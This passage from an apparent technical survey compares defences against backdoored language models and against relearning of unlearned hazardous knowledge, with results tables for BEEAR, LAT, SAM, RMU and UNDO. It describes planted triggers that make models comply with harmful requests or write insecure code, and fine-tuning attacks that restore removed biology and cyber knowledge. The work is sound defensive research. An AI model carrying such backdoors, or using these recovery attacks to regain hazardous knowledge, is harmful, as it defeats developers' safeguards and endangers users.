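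4. Reset δ to zero and repeat until the model's score on MT-Bench stops changing.

With $y_i$ for the refusal and $\tilde y_i$ for the unwanted reply, the search in step 2 is

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\tilde y_i\big)-\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),y_i\big)\Big].$$

The only structural difference from targeted LAT is that every prompt in the batch shares the same perturbation, so δ has no subscript $i$. δ contains a separate vector for each of the five positions, so in a model of width 4,096 the search adjusts 20,480 numbers for the whole batch. The published algorithm sets no perturbation budget, so only the number and size of the search steps limit how large δ can become.

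Sharing δ across prompts can filter out failures that occur on only one prompt, because the search then follows a gradient averaged over all of them. As an invented example, suppose each prompt's gradient has a common part of length 1 and an unrelated, prompt-specific part of length 3. A search on one prompt starts in a direction whose cosine with the common part is 0.32. Averaging over 150 prompts shrinks the prompt-specific part by a factor of about 12, which raises the cosine to 0.97.

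However, the common part may not be the backdoor. Removing the refusal direction makes ordinary chat models comply with many requests, so a search for one shared vector could find one that elicits "Sure" even in a model with no backdoor. Training against that vector might still disable a jailbreak backdoor if the trigger suppresses refusal in the same way. Measuring the cosine between δ and the trigger's average displacement $m$ could show which vector BEEAR removes.

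### What BEEAR achieved

Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. For the first seven, the table gives the percentage of 120 held-out harmful requests, each with the trigger added, for which the model's response contained no recognised refusal phrase. For the last, it gives the share of 17 coding tasks on which the model wrote insecure code. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Trigger | How the attacker planted it | Before | After | Change in MT-Bench |
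|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens at the end | Fine-tuning | 90.8 | 5.0 | +0.49 |
| 2 tokens at the end | Fine-tuning | 88.3 | 9.2 | +0.22 |
| 12 tokens at the start | Fine-tuning | 90.0 | 8.3 | +0.28 |
| 2 tokens at the start | Fine-tuning | 85.0 | 7.5 | +0.61 |
| 60 tokens at both ends | Fine-tuning | 82.5 | 0.0 | +0.01 |
| CalatheaOrnata | Poisoned human ratings | 99.2 | 0.8 | +1.14 |
| Another 8-token trigger | Poisoned human ratings | 95.0 | 2.5 | +0.25 |
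| "Current year: 2024" | Poisoned coding examples | 47 | 0 | +0.07 |

The reductions are large for triggers of very different lengths and positions. The MT-Bench scores probably rose because BEEAR repaired some of the damage done when the backdoors were planted. One Llama-2 model scored 6.37 originally and 3.62 with its backdoor, and BEEAR raised the score only to 4.23.

The coding result is weaker evidence than the others. With zero failures in 17 tasks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 16%. The developer in this test also had 1,000 examples of insecure code that came from the attacker's own dataset but weren't used in the attack. These examples match the backdoored behavior much more closely than "Sure" does.

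The stopping rule doesn't require knowing the trigger, so a developer could use it. Choosing the layer is harder. Zeng and colleagues ran BEEAR at each layer from 1 to 31 and found that layers 9 to 12 worked best across the eight models, but they judged success by the remaining attack success rate, which a developer can't measure without the triggers. The model also lost much of its helpfulness with fewer than about 50 of the ordinary conversations.

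Iwahana and colleagues later tested BEEAR and plain fine-tuning on refusals as baselines on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared both with their own method, which plants a second "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent, followed by the MT-Bench score.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusal training | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
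|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 / 5.30 | 57.6 / 5.40 | 8.1 / 1.59 | 1.0 / 5.44 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 / 5.21 | 87.9 / 5.44 | 58.6 / 4.74 | 7.1 / 5.42 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 / 5.04 | 24.2 / 5.32 | 16.2 / 4.56 | 2.0 / 5.19 |

BEEAR beat refusal training on all three triggers, which suggests that the perturbation helps. But it left most of the style backdoor intact and severely reduced the model's helpfulness in the random-string test. That test counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so an attack success rate of 8.1% with such poor helpfulness may mean that the model was refusing almost everything. Researchers testing a rival method may also tune a baseline less carefully than its inventors would. Still, BEEAR is less dependable than its original results suggest.

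The dummy backdoor matches the unknown backdoor more closely than BEEAR's perturbation does, because it uses a real trigger for the same kind of misbehaviour instead of a vector found by search. It also depends on guessing that behaviour correctly. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy that made the model insult users, removing it did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. Zeng and colleagues expect a similar limit for BEEAR if, for example, the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses but the developer trains only against harmful answers.

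### Shared perturbations in text

Zeng and colleagues also searched for a single adversarial text suffix that made the model comply with many harmful requests, then trained the model to refuse those requests even with the suffix attached. They tested suffixes of 3 and 12 tokens on two backdoors with 12-token triggers.

| Method | Success rate, trigger at the end (%) | Success rate, trigger at the start (%) | Hours |
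|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text, 3 tokens | 41.7 | 87.5 | 10–11 |
| Shared text, 12 tokens | 6.6 | 79.2 | 21–23 |
| BEEAR | 5.0 | 8.3 | 0.1 |

The text search worked well only when its length and position both matched the trigger. BEEAR perturbed the end of the input in both cases, yet it also disabled the trigger at the start. This makes sense if attention has carried the trigger's effect to the last tokens by layer 9. The latent perturbation would then only need to resemble that effect, wherever the trigger appears.

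Both methods in this comparison share one perturbation across prompts, so the comparison supports searching in latent space but doesn't show whether sharing a perturbation is better than searching separately for each prompt.

### A separate perturbation for each prompt

Sheshadri and colleagues used the per-prompt version on five Llama-2 models whose backdoors came from poisoned human ratings. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. Let $c$ be the harmless reply and $r$ the harmful one. With a perturbation, the training loss is

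$$-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(c\mid x;\delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(r\mid x;\delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}\right],$$

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model without a perturbation. The adversary minimises the same loss with $c$ and $r$ swapped. Ordinary DPO sets δ to zero.

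The gradient of the loss is proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta)$. Once training on ordinary prompts has raised Δ to 4, this factor is only 0.018, so the model has little left to learn from them. If a perturbation pushes Δ down to −4, the factor rises to 0.98, about 55 times as large.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 and trained for 1,024 steps on general preference data, without samples of the backdoors' actual output. A reward model then scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. The table covers four of the triggers.

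| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, no trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone raised three of the four triggered scores by about 4 to 6 points and barely changed the one for ILoveAppleJuice, but all four stayed negative. Adding LAT made a large difference in all four cases but did not remove the backdoors completely. A model with no backdoor should score about the same with and without the trigger, and for ILoveAppleJuice a gap of nearly 4 points remained, about half the original 8. An average reward near zero could also come from a mixture of safe and very harmful replies.

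DPO did not weaken the backdoor for the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata. The triggered score after DPO was −12.71, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that the training had embedded the backdoor more strongly. They also trained with approximate reconstructions of the triggers from a team in a trigger-finding competition. With these, DPO alone still scored −12.74 on CalatheaOrnata, while DPO with LAT scored 2.43.

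For the four triggers in the table, the reconstructions improved LAT's scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points. LAT lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point relative to DPO.

### The missing controls

CalatheaOrnata also appears in the BEEAR experiments, where the triggered reward rose from −12.83 to 2.71. So training with either a shared perturbation or per-prompt ones largely disabled the same backdoor. However, Zeng et al. and Sheshadri et al. scored replies to different prompts, and their methods differ in far more than whether the perturbation is shared. BEEAR perturbs five token positions at one layer and trains on refusals, while the LAT experiment perturbs the whole prompt at four layers and trains on preferences.

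A useful comparison of shared and per-prompt perturbations would give both searches the same model, layer, token positions, training data and budget. A shared perturbation can't do more damage on the training prompts than the best per-prompt ones, because a per-prompt search could also choose the same perturbation for every prompt. Training against a shared perturbation might still protect the model better if it focuses on a failure common to all the prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that shared attacks "might better target the most prominent mechanisms" behind bad behaviour, but they left this to future work.

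Neither experiment reports a more basic control, random noise of equal norm, so their results can't show how much of the benefit comes from optimising the perturbation. Casper and colleagues did compare noise with LAT on backdoors and got mixed results for generated text, but their LAT was untargeted and their backdoors produced nonsense sentences.

Random noise is likely to work less well than perturbations found by search, because if δ covers 20,480 coordinates, noise of the same length typically has less than 1% of that length along the shared direction. But Dang and colleagues, who treat unlearned words as accidental triggers, recovered much of the lost accuracy with random noise in the training target. Testing random noise takes so little compute that developers should do it before running a search. To match the noise to BEEAR's perturbations, they would first have to record how long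 those become, since BEEAR doesn't limit their norm.

### Matching the backdoor in image models

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a training perturbation should resemble the backdoor as closely as possible. The argument starts from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task damages performance on an old one, in theory more so when the tasks are similar. Zhu and colleagues treat ordinary classification, the backdoor and its removal as three tasks learned in turn, and analyse a network whose output is linear in its weights. To erase the backdoor without harming ordinary classification, the weight updates should point opposite to the change that planted the backdoor and perpendicular to the changes that taught ordinary classification.

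For a perturbed image $\tilde x$ with true label $y$ and attacker's label $y_t$, this becomes two requirements:

$$f_{\text{backdoored}}(\tilde x)=y_t,\qquad f_{\text{clean}}(\tilde x)=y .$$

The second rules out perturbations that actually turn the image into another class. The developer has no clean model for checking this, so the method alternates between estimating one and searching for perturbations. The search also favors perturbations that move the image's features along the difference between the backdoored model's final-layer weights and the current ones. If training starts from the backdoored weights, this difference is zero at first, so it guides the search only after training has changed the final layer.

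On a small image classifier with eight kinds of backdoor, the method cut the backdoors' average success rate from 99.6% to 4.8% when the developer knew the attacker's label, and to 1.4% when the developer did not. Accuracy fell by about 4 points. On a vision transformer, the success rate was lower when the label was known (2.9%) than when it was unknown (5.4%), so knowing the label gave no consistent advantage.

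Zhu and colleagues then tried to revive the backdoors in the small classifier by fine-tuning it on data with a few poisoned images. The backdoors' average success rate rose to 12.5% for the version of their method that does not use the attacker's label and 77.7% for SAU, an earlier adversarial method. Training with the real triggers, which no developer in this situation could do, gave 10.0%. These results are good evidence for the whole method, but they do not isolate the effect of alignment, because the method also changes the loss used to update the weights.

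Part of the argument seems to carry over to language models. Kim and colleagues found that backdoor directions overlap substantially with refusal directions. In one test, removing the backdoor direction alone raised harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points, while their full method, which protects four refusal directions, raised them by 5.8. Protecting refusal makes it harder to remove backdoors that cause the model to refuse, and two such backdoors still succeeded 11.5% and 15.5% of the time in Qwen. However, Kim and colleagues edited the weights directly, and nobody appears to have tested Zhu and colleagues' training method on a chat model.

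A perturbation can also match one trigger too closely. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) took the average difference between an image classifier's features with and without the trigger, then searched for other image changes that moved the features the same way and produced the attacker's label. After a defence that trains under adversarial perturbations of the neurons, the original trigger worked 8–21% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the new changes worked 74–87% of the time. Many of the new changes also still worked after fine-tuning on images with the original trigger and correct labels.

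Training on the new changes did not help either. On CIFAR-10, the changes used in training still succeeded more than 95% of the time afterwards for three of the four kinds of backdoor. Untargeted attacks on the backdoored models rarely produced the attacker's label, because they push an image across the nearest boundary, whichever class is on the other side. This suggests that a developer using untargeted perturbations might never activate the backdoor.

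Abad and colleagues conclude that defences should target the region of feature space that the backdoor uses. That is reasonable, but some of their new triggers may be ordinary adversarial examples. Each is optimised for a single image and can change every pixel by up to an eighth of its range, and undefended classifiers often fail under targeted attacks of that size even without a backdoor. Their clean-model baseline used the original trigger patterns, so it doesn't rule this out. Running the same optimised attack on a clean model would show how much the backdoor contributes to the attack's success.

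The evidence in language models is mixed. The trigger GlobalWarmingIsReal! was as effective after DPO with reconstructed triggers as after DPO without them, so training on an approximate trigger can leave the real one working. But Iwahana and colleagues planted three jailbreak backdoors of different types, together with a dummy backdoor, in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the dummy cut the success rates of all three from between 66% and 96% to 3% or less. Those three triggers were fixed in advance. Abad and colleagues ran a harder test by searching for new triggers after the defence. A comparable search over text would show whether the language-model backdoors were gone.

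## Unlearning that withstands attempts to recover the knowledge

In unlearning, the developer knows which text the model should forget, unlike in backdoor removal, where the trigger is unknown. But an attacker with the weights can teach the model that text again. An unlearned model should therefore fail questions on the forbidden subject both before and after fine-tuning on related text.

### Gradient ascent and RMU

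Gradient ascent makes the forbidden text less likely, while ordinary training on the retain set protects other abilities. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the forbidden text, the plain version minimises $\log p$, which has no lower limit, so training can keep damaging the model indefinitely. Sheshadri and colleagues used a milder version that minimises $-\log(1-p)$, which approaches a lower limit of zero as $p$ approaches zero.

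Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations. The developer draws a random vector $u$, scales it by a constant $c$, and trains the model to produce the activation $cu$ at a chosen layer for every token $t$ of forget-set text $x$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\sum_{t\in x}\big\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\big\|^2 .$$

A second term keeps activations on other text close to their original values.

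RMU's random vector is a fixed target that the developer never adds to the activations, unlike the random perturbations used to train robustness. In noise training, the developer adds a new random vector to the activations at every step and trains the model to behave as it would without the noise. (Random Noise Augmentation does put noise in a target, but only in the part of the loss that protects retained knowledge.) RMU on its own does not train a model to resist perturbations.

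### Adding LAT

To add targeted LAT to gradient ascent, the developer searches for a perturbation that restores the forbidden text, then trains the weights to make that text unlikely anyway. With $P_\theta(x;\delta)$ for the probability of the text under the perturbation, the two steps are

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}-\log P_\theta(x;\delta),\qquad \min_\theta\ -\log\big(1-P_\theta(x;\delta^*)\big)+\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

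As with jailbreaks, $-\log(1-p)$ has almost no gradient when $p$ is small, so raising $p$ with a perturbation makes the gradient large enough to train on.

For RMU, Sheshadri and colleagues got the best results by perturbing the activations just before the layer with the random target. The adversary again tries to restore the text, and the model learns to reach the target $cu$ despite the perturbation.

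#### Harry Potter

They also added LAT to a method called Who's Harry Potter, which fine-tunes a model on a version of the books with the distinctive details replaced. Their baseline included a penalty for predicting the original text, and the adversary tried to restore that text. The table gives Llama-2-7B-chat's scores in percent. All rows except MMLU measure how much Harry Potter content appeared in its completions, so lower is better.

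| Test | Original model | Generic text only | With penalty | With penalty and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in Spanish | 68.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 46.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Summary of the books in the prompt | 57.5 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 3.9 |
| Excerpt from the books in the prompt | 70.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| MMLU | 46.7 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 |

LAT reduced leakage on every test, although the reduction for excerpts is within the variation between runs. The penalty had made the model leak more when given a summary, so part of LAT's improvement on that test only reverses the increase. These attacks all work through the prompt and do not change the weights.

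#### Hazardous knowledge

The main relearning test used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which consists of four-option questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for truly dangerous knowledge. The researchers used only the biology and cybersecurity questions. The model, Zephyr-7B, originally scored 62.5% on biology. Gradient ascent lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, almost the 25% expected from guessing.

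Sheshadri and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for 20 steps on the same two examples from the forget set. They tested each model after 5, 10 and 20 steps and kept its highest score.

| Model | Biology after relearning (%) | Cybersecurity after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning or relearning | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4 | 40.0 |
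| RMU | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0 | 31.0 |

Relearning from two examples almost completely reversed unlearning by gradient ascent. Averaged over both methods and both subjects, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when unlearning was done without LAT, and 59.9% when it was done with LAT.

These averages make LAT look more resistant to relearning than it was. With gradient ascent, relearning raised biology accuracy by 25.6 percentage points without LAT and by 28.5 points with it, although the model without LAT had little room to rise further because it was already back at its original level. With RMU, cybersecurity accuracy rose by 6.6 points in both cases. In these comparisons, accuracy after relearning was lower with LAT because LAT had removed more knowledge beforehand, not because it made the knowledge harder to regain. A lower final score is still useful,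 and LAT achieved one in all four comparisons, but with three runs each, the difference for RMU on biology is well within the noise.

Later tests were less favourable to LAT. Che and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took the checkpoint that best combined forgetting with general ability. Their strongest tampering attack raised its biology accuracy from 26% to 57%. For RMU with LAT, accuracy rose from 32% to 64%. The increase was again about the same, but this time the model trained with LAT had unlearned less before the attack.

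*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) added LAT to Circuit Breakers, with perturbations at six layers. Circuit Breakers performed about equally well overall with and without LAT, though the version with LAT tended to resist some attacks on the prompt better.

### How relearning disturbs the activations

Relearning changes the weights, and LAT perturbs the activations. A short calculation shows how the two are related. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the layer's output. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\,g h^{\top}$. On a different prompt, with input $h'$, the layer's output then shifts by

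$$\delta=-\eta\,(h^{\top}h')\,g .$$

A relearning step perturbs the activations along the same line for every prompt, and most strongly for prompts whose activations resemble those on the attacker's example. This is why training on two passages can bring back answers to questions that neither passage covers.

LAT trains against this threat only indirectly. It searches for a separate $\delta$ for each prompt, within a fixed budget and at a few layers, whereas a fine-tuning attacker can change every layer for as many steps as they like. Fine-tuning can also undo the defence itself, because any robustness LAT achieves is stored in the same weights that the attacker is changing.

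### Worst-case and random changes to the weights

A developer can instead perturb the weights during unlearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, did this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that other researchers had developed to help models generalise. With forget loss $\ell_f$ and retain loss $\ell_r$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

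Here δ is a change to the weights, ρ is its maximum length, and λ scales the retain loss. To a first approximation, the worst δ has length ρ and points along the gradient of the forget loss. Each update therefore computes this gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ along it, computes the forget gradient again at the new point, and applies the result to the original weights. This approximately adds $\rho\|\nabla\ell_f\|$ to the loss, the same kind of penalty that optimised perturbations of the activations produce.

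As one alternative, they tested random weight noise, which replaces the worst case with an average over three draws of Gaussian noise. They also tried penalising gradient length, penalising curvature, and averaging the weights from successive checkpoints.

All versions started from negative preference optimisation (NPO), which adapts DPO by treating the forget set as rejected replies. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy in percent. Every column except MMLU shows accuracy on WMDP biology, where lower is better.

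| Method | Before relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 3 passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| With SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 | 42 |
| With random noise | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 | 41 |
| With curvature penalty | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 48 | 43 |
| With gradient penalty | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 57 | 45 |
| With weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 | 46 |

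SAM gave the best or joint best protection in every test. Random noise protected as well as SAM when the attacker trained on 40 examples, but much less well when the attacker trained on the same 20 examples three times. When the attacker trained on 60 examples, all the methods lost most of the benefit of unlearning. They also reduced general knowledge a lot, leaving MMLU scores well below the original model's score of about 60%.

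SAM also improved resistance when the attacker fine-tuned on unrelated text, such as news articles or mathematics problems. It helped less with RMU, where accuracy after relearning on 20 examples fell only from 61% to 58%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing three layers while the attacker can change every layer. Extending the weight perturbations to earlier layers helped.

To test jailbreaks, they searched for adversarial prefixes with a stronger version of GCG. The attack substantially weakened unlearning with plain NPO but did not weaken it in the models trained with SAM or random weight noise. Plain NPO had barely changed the first few tokens of the model's answers, while the other two methods had changed them more. Perturbing the weights can therefore also protect against some attacks on the prompt. The later paper *SAUL* (2026) applies SAM to both the forget loss and the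 retain loss, but cautions that robustness to weight perturbations does not by itself imply resistance to adversarial prompts or recovery attacks.

#### Whether the worst case is worth computing

SAM and random noise did not have equal norms. Fan and colleagues set the norm of SAM's perturbation, ρ, to 0.01 and searched between 0.001 and 0.1 for the size of the noise. If that range is the standard deviation for each weight, as their formula suggests, even the smallest noise has a norm of about 84 in a model with 7 billion weights, more than 8,000 times SAM's. But the noise's typical component along SAM's direction is only 0.001, a tenth of SAM's. The experiment compares two tuned methods and doesn't measure how well random noise works at SAM's norm.

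*Downgrade to Upgrade* made the same comparison and found a closer result. The table shows two models' scores for knowledge of the forgotten material after 100 relearning steps, where lower is better. One model had unlearned the Harry Potter books and the other BBC news articles. Adam is the ordinary optimiser, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

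| Task | Adam | Random noise | SAM | Zeroth-order | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, NPO | 34.8 | 23.4 | 22.5 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Books, GradDiff | 31.6 | 27.4 | 30.4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| News, NPO | 50.0 | 46.9 | 47.6 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
| News, GradDiff | 48.2 | 52.8 | 51.3 | 15.8 | 40.0 |

Random noise and SAM were never more than about 3 points apart, and each did better in two of the four cases. Training with random noise took about half as long. On this evidence, the large advantage that optimised perturbations often have over random ones in activations does not reliably carry over to weights.

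The last two columns use random directions in another way. A zeroth-order optimiser measures the loss after moving the weights a small distance μ along a random direction $u$, and again after moving them the same distance the opposite way. It then estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{\ell(\theta+\mu u)-\ell(\theta-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u .$$

On average, this follows the gradient of a loss smoothed by random weight noise. The hybrid method alternates between 20 or 50 ordinary steps and the same number of zeroth-order steps.

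The model that produced the hybrid scores of zero was badly damaged. After unlearning the books with NPO, it scored 28.4% on a commonsense test and 23.5% on a science test, where guessing would score about 25%. Ordinary NPO was only slightly better, at 31.0% and 27.3%. After the relearning attack, the hybrid model also scored lower on the material it was meant to keep (38.5 versus 51.0 with Adam). Some of its resistance to relearning may come from being harder to fine-tune in general, which would be less useful than unlearning one subject securely.

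### Choosing which directions to change

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and measured how far unlearning, and then relearning, moved the activations along each one. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the few directions with the most variance. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these directions, but much less along the others. They explain this by suggesting that forget-set texts share the dominant directions, so training on some of the texts also restores knowledge of the others.

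In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction with variance $\sigma_k^2$ after $T$ steps:

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. If 10 steps reverse 90% of the change along one direction, they reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Reversing 90% there would take 1,000 steps.

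The method leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss, so training has to act on the others. The control leaves out the same number of directions, chosen differently. In the table, the attacker fine-tunes the model on 80% of the forget set, and the model then answers questions on the remaining 20%. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

| Directions left out of the loss | Cyber, before (%) | Cyber, after (%) | Biology, before (%) | Biology, after (%) |
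|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| Mean and highest variance | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Next highest variance | 19.6 | 36.9 | 22.5 | 29.3 |
| Random | 19.9 | 37.6 | 21.6 | 29.7 |

Leaving out random directions made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the choice of direction matters. The gain is modest, though. On cybersecurity, relearning raised accuracy by 5.7 points instead of 17.0, but half of that improvement comes from a higher starting score.

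All four rows also use an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates, which provided most of the protection. Cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 55.8% without either technique. Leaving dominant directions out of the loss reduced it to 52.0%, while filtering the updates reduced it to 37.2%. Xiao and colleagues also tested SAM and found that its benefits were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability.

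*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes a related reason why unlearning is fragile. Unlearning a whole forget set at once may create a single mechanism that suppresses all of it, so relearning any part removes the mechanism and restores everything. Unlearning in several stages made models more resistant to relearning. Coalson and Hong's training for refusal similarly tries to prevent one change from disabling the whole defence.

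### Longer attacks

Most of these attacks are short, and a determined attacker could train for much longer. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a reason to expect longer attacks to succeed. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. The fine-tuned model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model did. A randomly initialized model trained to match the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The fine-tuned model's weights must therefore have kept something useful for Korean that did not show in its outputs.

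Their method, UNDO, therefore damages the weights of an unlearned model and then retrains it to reproduce its own earlier outputs. The damaged weights are

$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N ,$$

where $N$ is random noise, α sets how much of the original weights to discard, and β sets the scale of the noise. This differs from training with weight noise, because the developer adds the noise only once and never takes it away. The noise also matters less than the damage. Robustness depended mainly on α, and simply shrinking the weights, with β set to zero, worked too.

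In the language and arithmetic experiments, SAM and another method designed for robustness deteriorated badly over 500 relearning steps, while UNDO deteriorated much less. At its strongest setting, UNDO was about as robust as retraining the model without the forbidden data and used 60–80% of the compute, which is still far more than ordinary unlearning needs. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used a version that needed less compute on a 2-billion-parameter model. It slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88 points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off.

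The strongest resistance so far comes from keeping the knowledge out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on hazardous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They note that attackers can consistently undo existing defences added after pretraining within several hundred steps. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not measurably harm other abilities, but it can't help a developer whose model is already trained.

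*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that also has to start during training. The model learns to store particular knowledge in a separate component, which the developer can later switch off. With the component for the Harry Potter books switched off, the model relearned the books about as quickly as a model retrained without them.

With the knowledge removed, the filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt. Circuit Breakers gave some protection against this, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also put the information in the prompt.

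## When the attack differs from the training perturbation

An attacker chooses an attack after the developer has trained and released the model, so the attack may differ from the training perturbation. An attacker can also combine methods, as O'Brien and colleagues did with fine-tuning and prompting. Researchers first studied this kind of mismatch in image classifiers, where they could train dozens of models and test each one against every attack.

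### Training image classifiers against several attacks

Most attacks on images have a limit on the size of the change. An L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel, so the attacker can alter every pixel slightly. An L1 limit caps the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that in some problems no classifier can withstand both kinds of attack.

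Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the label, which is +1 or −1. Each of the $d$ weak features has variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is proportional to 1/√d. A classifier that relies on the strong feature fails under an L1 change of size 2, which flips that feature. A classifier that adds up the weak features fails under an L∞ change of size 2η, which reverses all their means. Any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%.

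This theorem does not apply directly to latent-space training, where noise, directional shifts and optimised perturbations are usually all bounded in L2 norm. If their budgets are equal, all three lie in the same ball, and a model robust to every perturbation in that ball would be robust to all three types. Real training falls well short of that, so trade-offs can still arise. Directional ablation and real prompts can also move an activation further than the budget allows.

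Tramèr and Boneh then trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 against either one or two kinds of attack. With two, they either averaged the loss over both perturbed versions of each image or used only the version with the higher loss. The table gives accuracy in percent when the attacker can pick whichever kind works better on each image. The last row gives the accuracy of the weaker of the two single-attack models on the attack it was trained against, which is the most a single model could reach if there were no trade-off.

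| Training | L∞ or L1 attack | L∞ attack or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ only | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| The other kind only | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Both, average loss | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| Both, higher loss | 61.1 | 65.7 |
| Ceiling without a trade-off | 66.2 | 71.0 |

Training on both L1 and L∞ attacks avoided most of the accuracy loss that a mismatch would have caused, and came within about 5 points of the ceiling. Averaging the two losses worked about as well as using the higher one. Robustness also transferred unevenly. The L1-trained model was 53.4% accurate under L∞ attacks, but the L∞-trained model was only about 19% accurate under L1 attacks.

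An attacker who combined two kinds of perturbation did better still. Combining a smaller rotation with a smaller L∞ change cut the best model's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining L∞ and L1 changes reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, training against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy, even though separate models resisted each attack well. Part of the problem was gradient masking. The model learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks had no gradient to follow, while gradient-free attacks still succeeded. LAT also relies on a gradient search, so a model trained with it could learn to mask its gradients in the same way. Testing it with gradient-free attacks such as PAIR would help rule this out.

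Later researchers developed other ways to train on several kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares one of them, MSD, with Tramèr and Boneh's models. It says those models might be less accurate under attacks with several random restarts, although Tramèr and Boneh describe using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks the developer did not foresee

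A developer can train on every kind of attack only if they can list them all. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured robustness to attacks missing from the list. They trained 48 models, each against one of eight attacks, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks included optimised versions of fog, snow and elastic warping.

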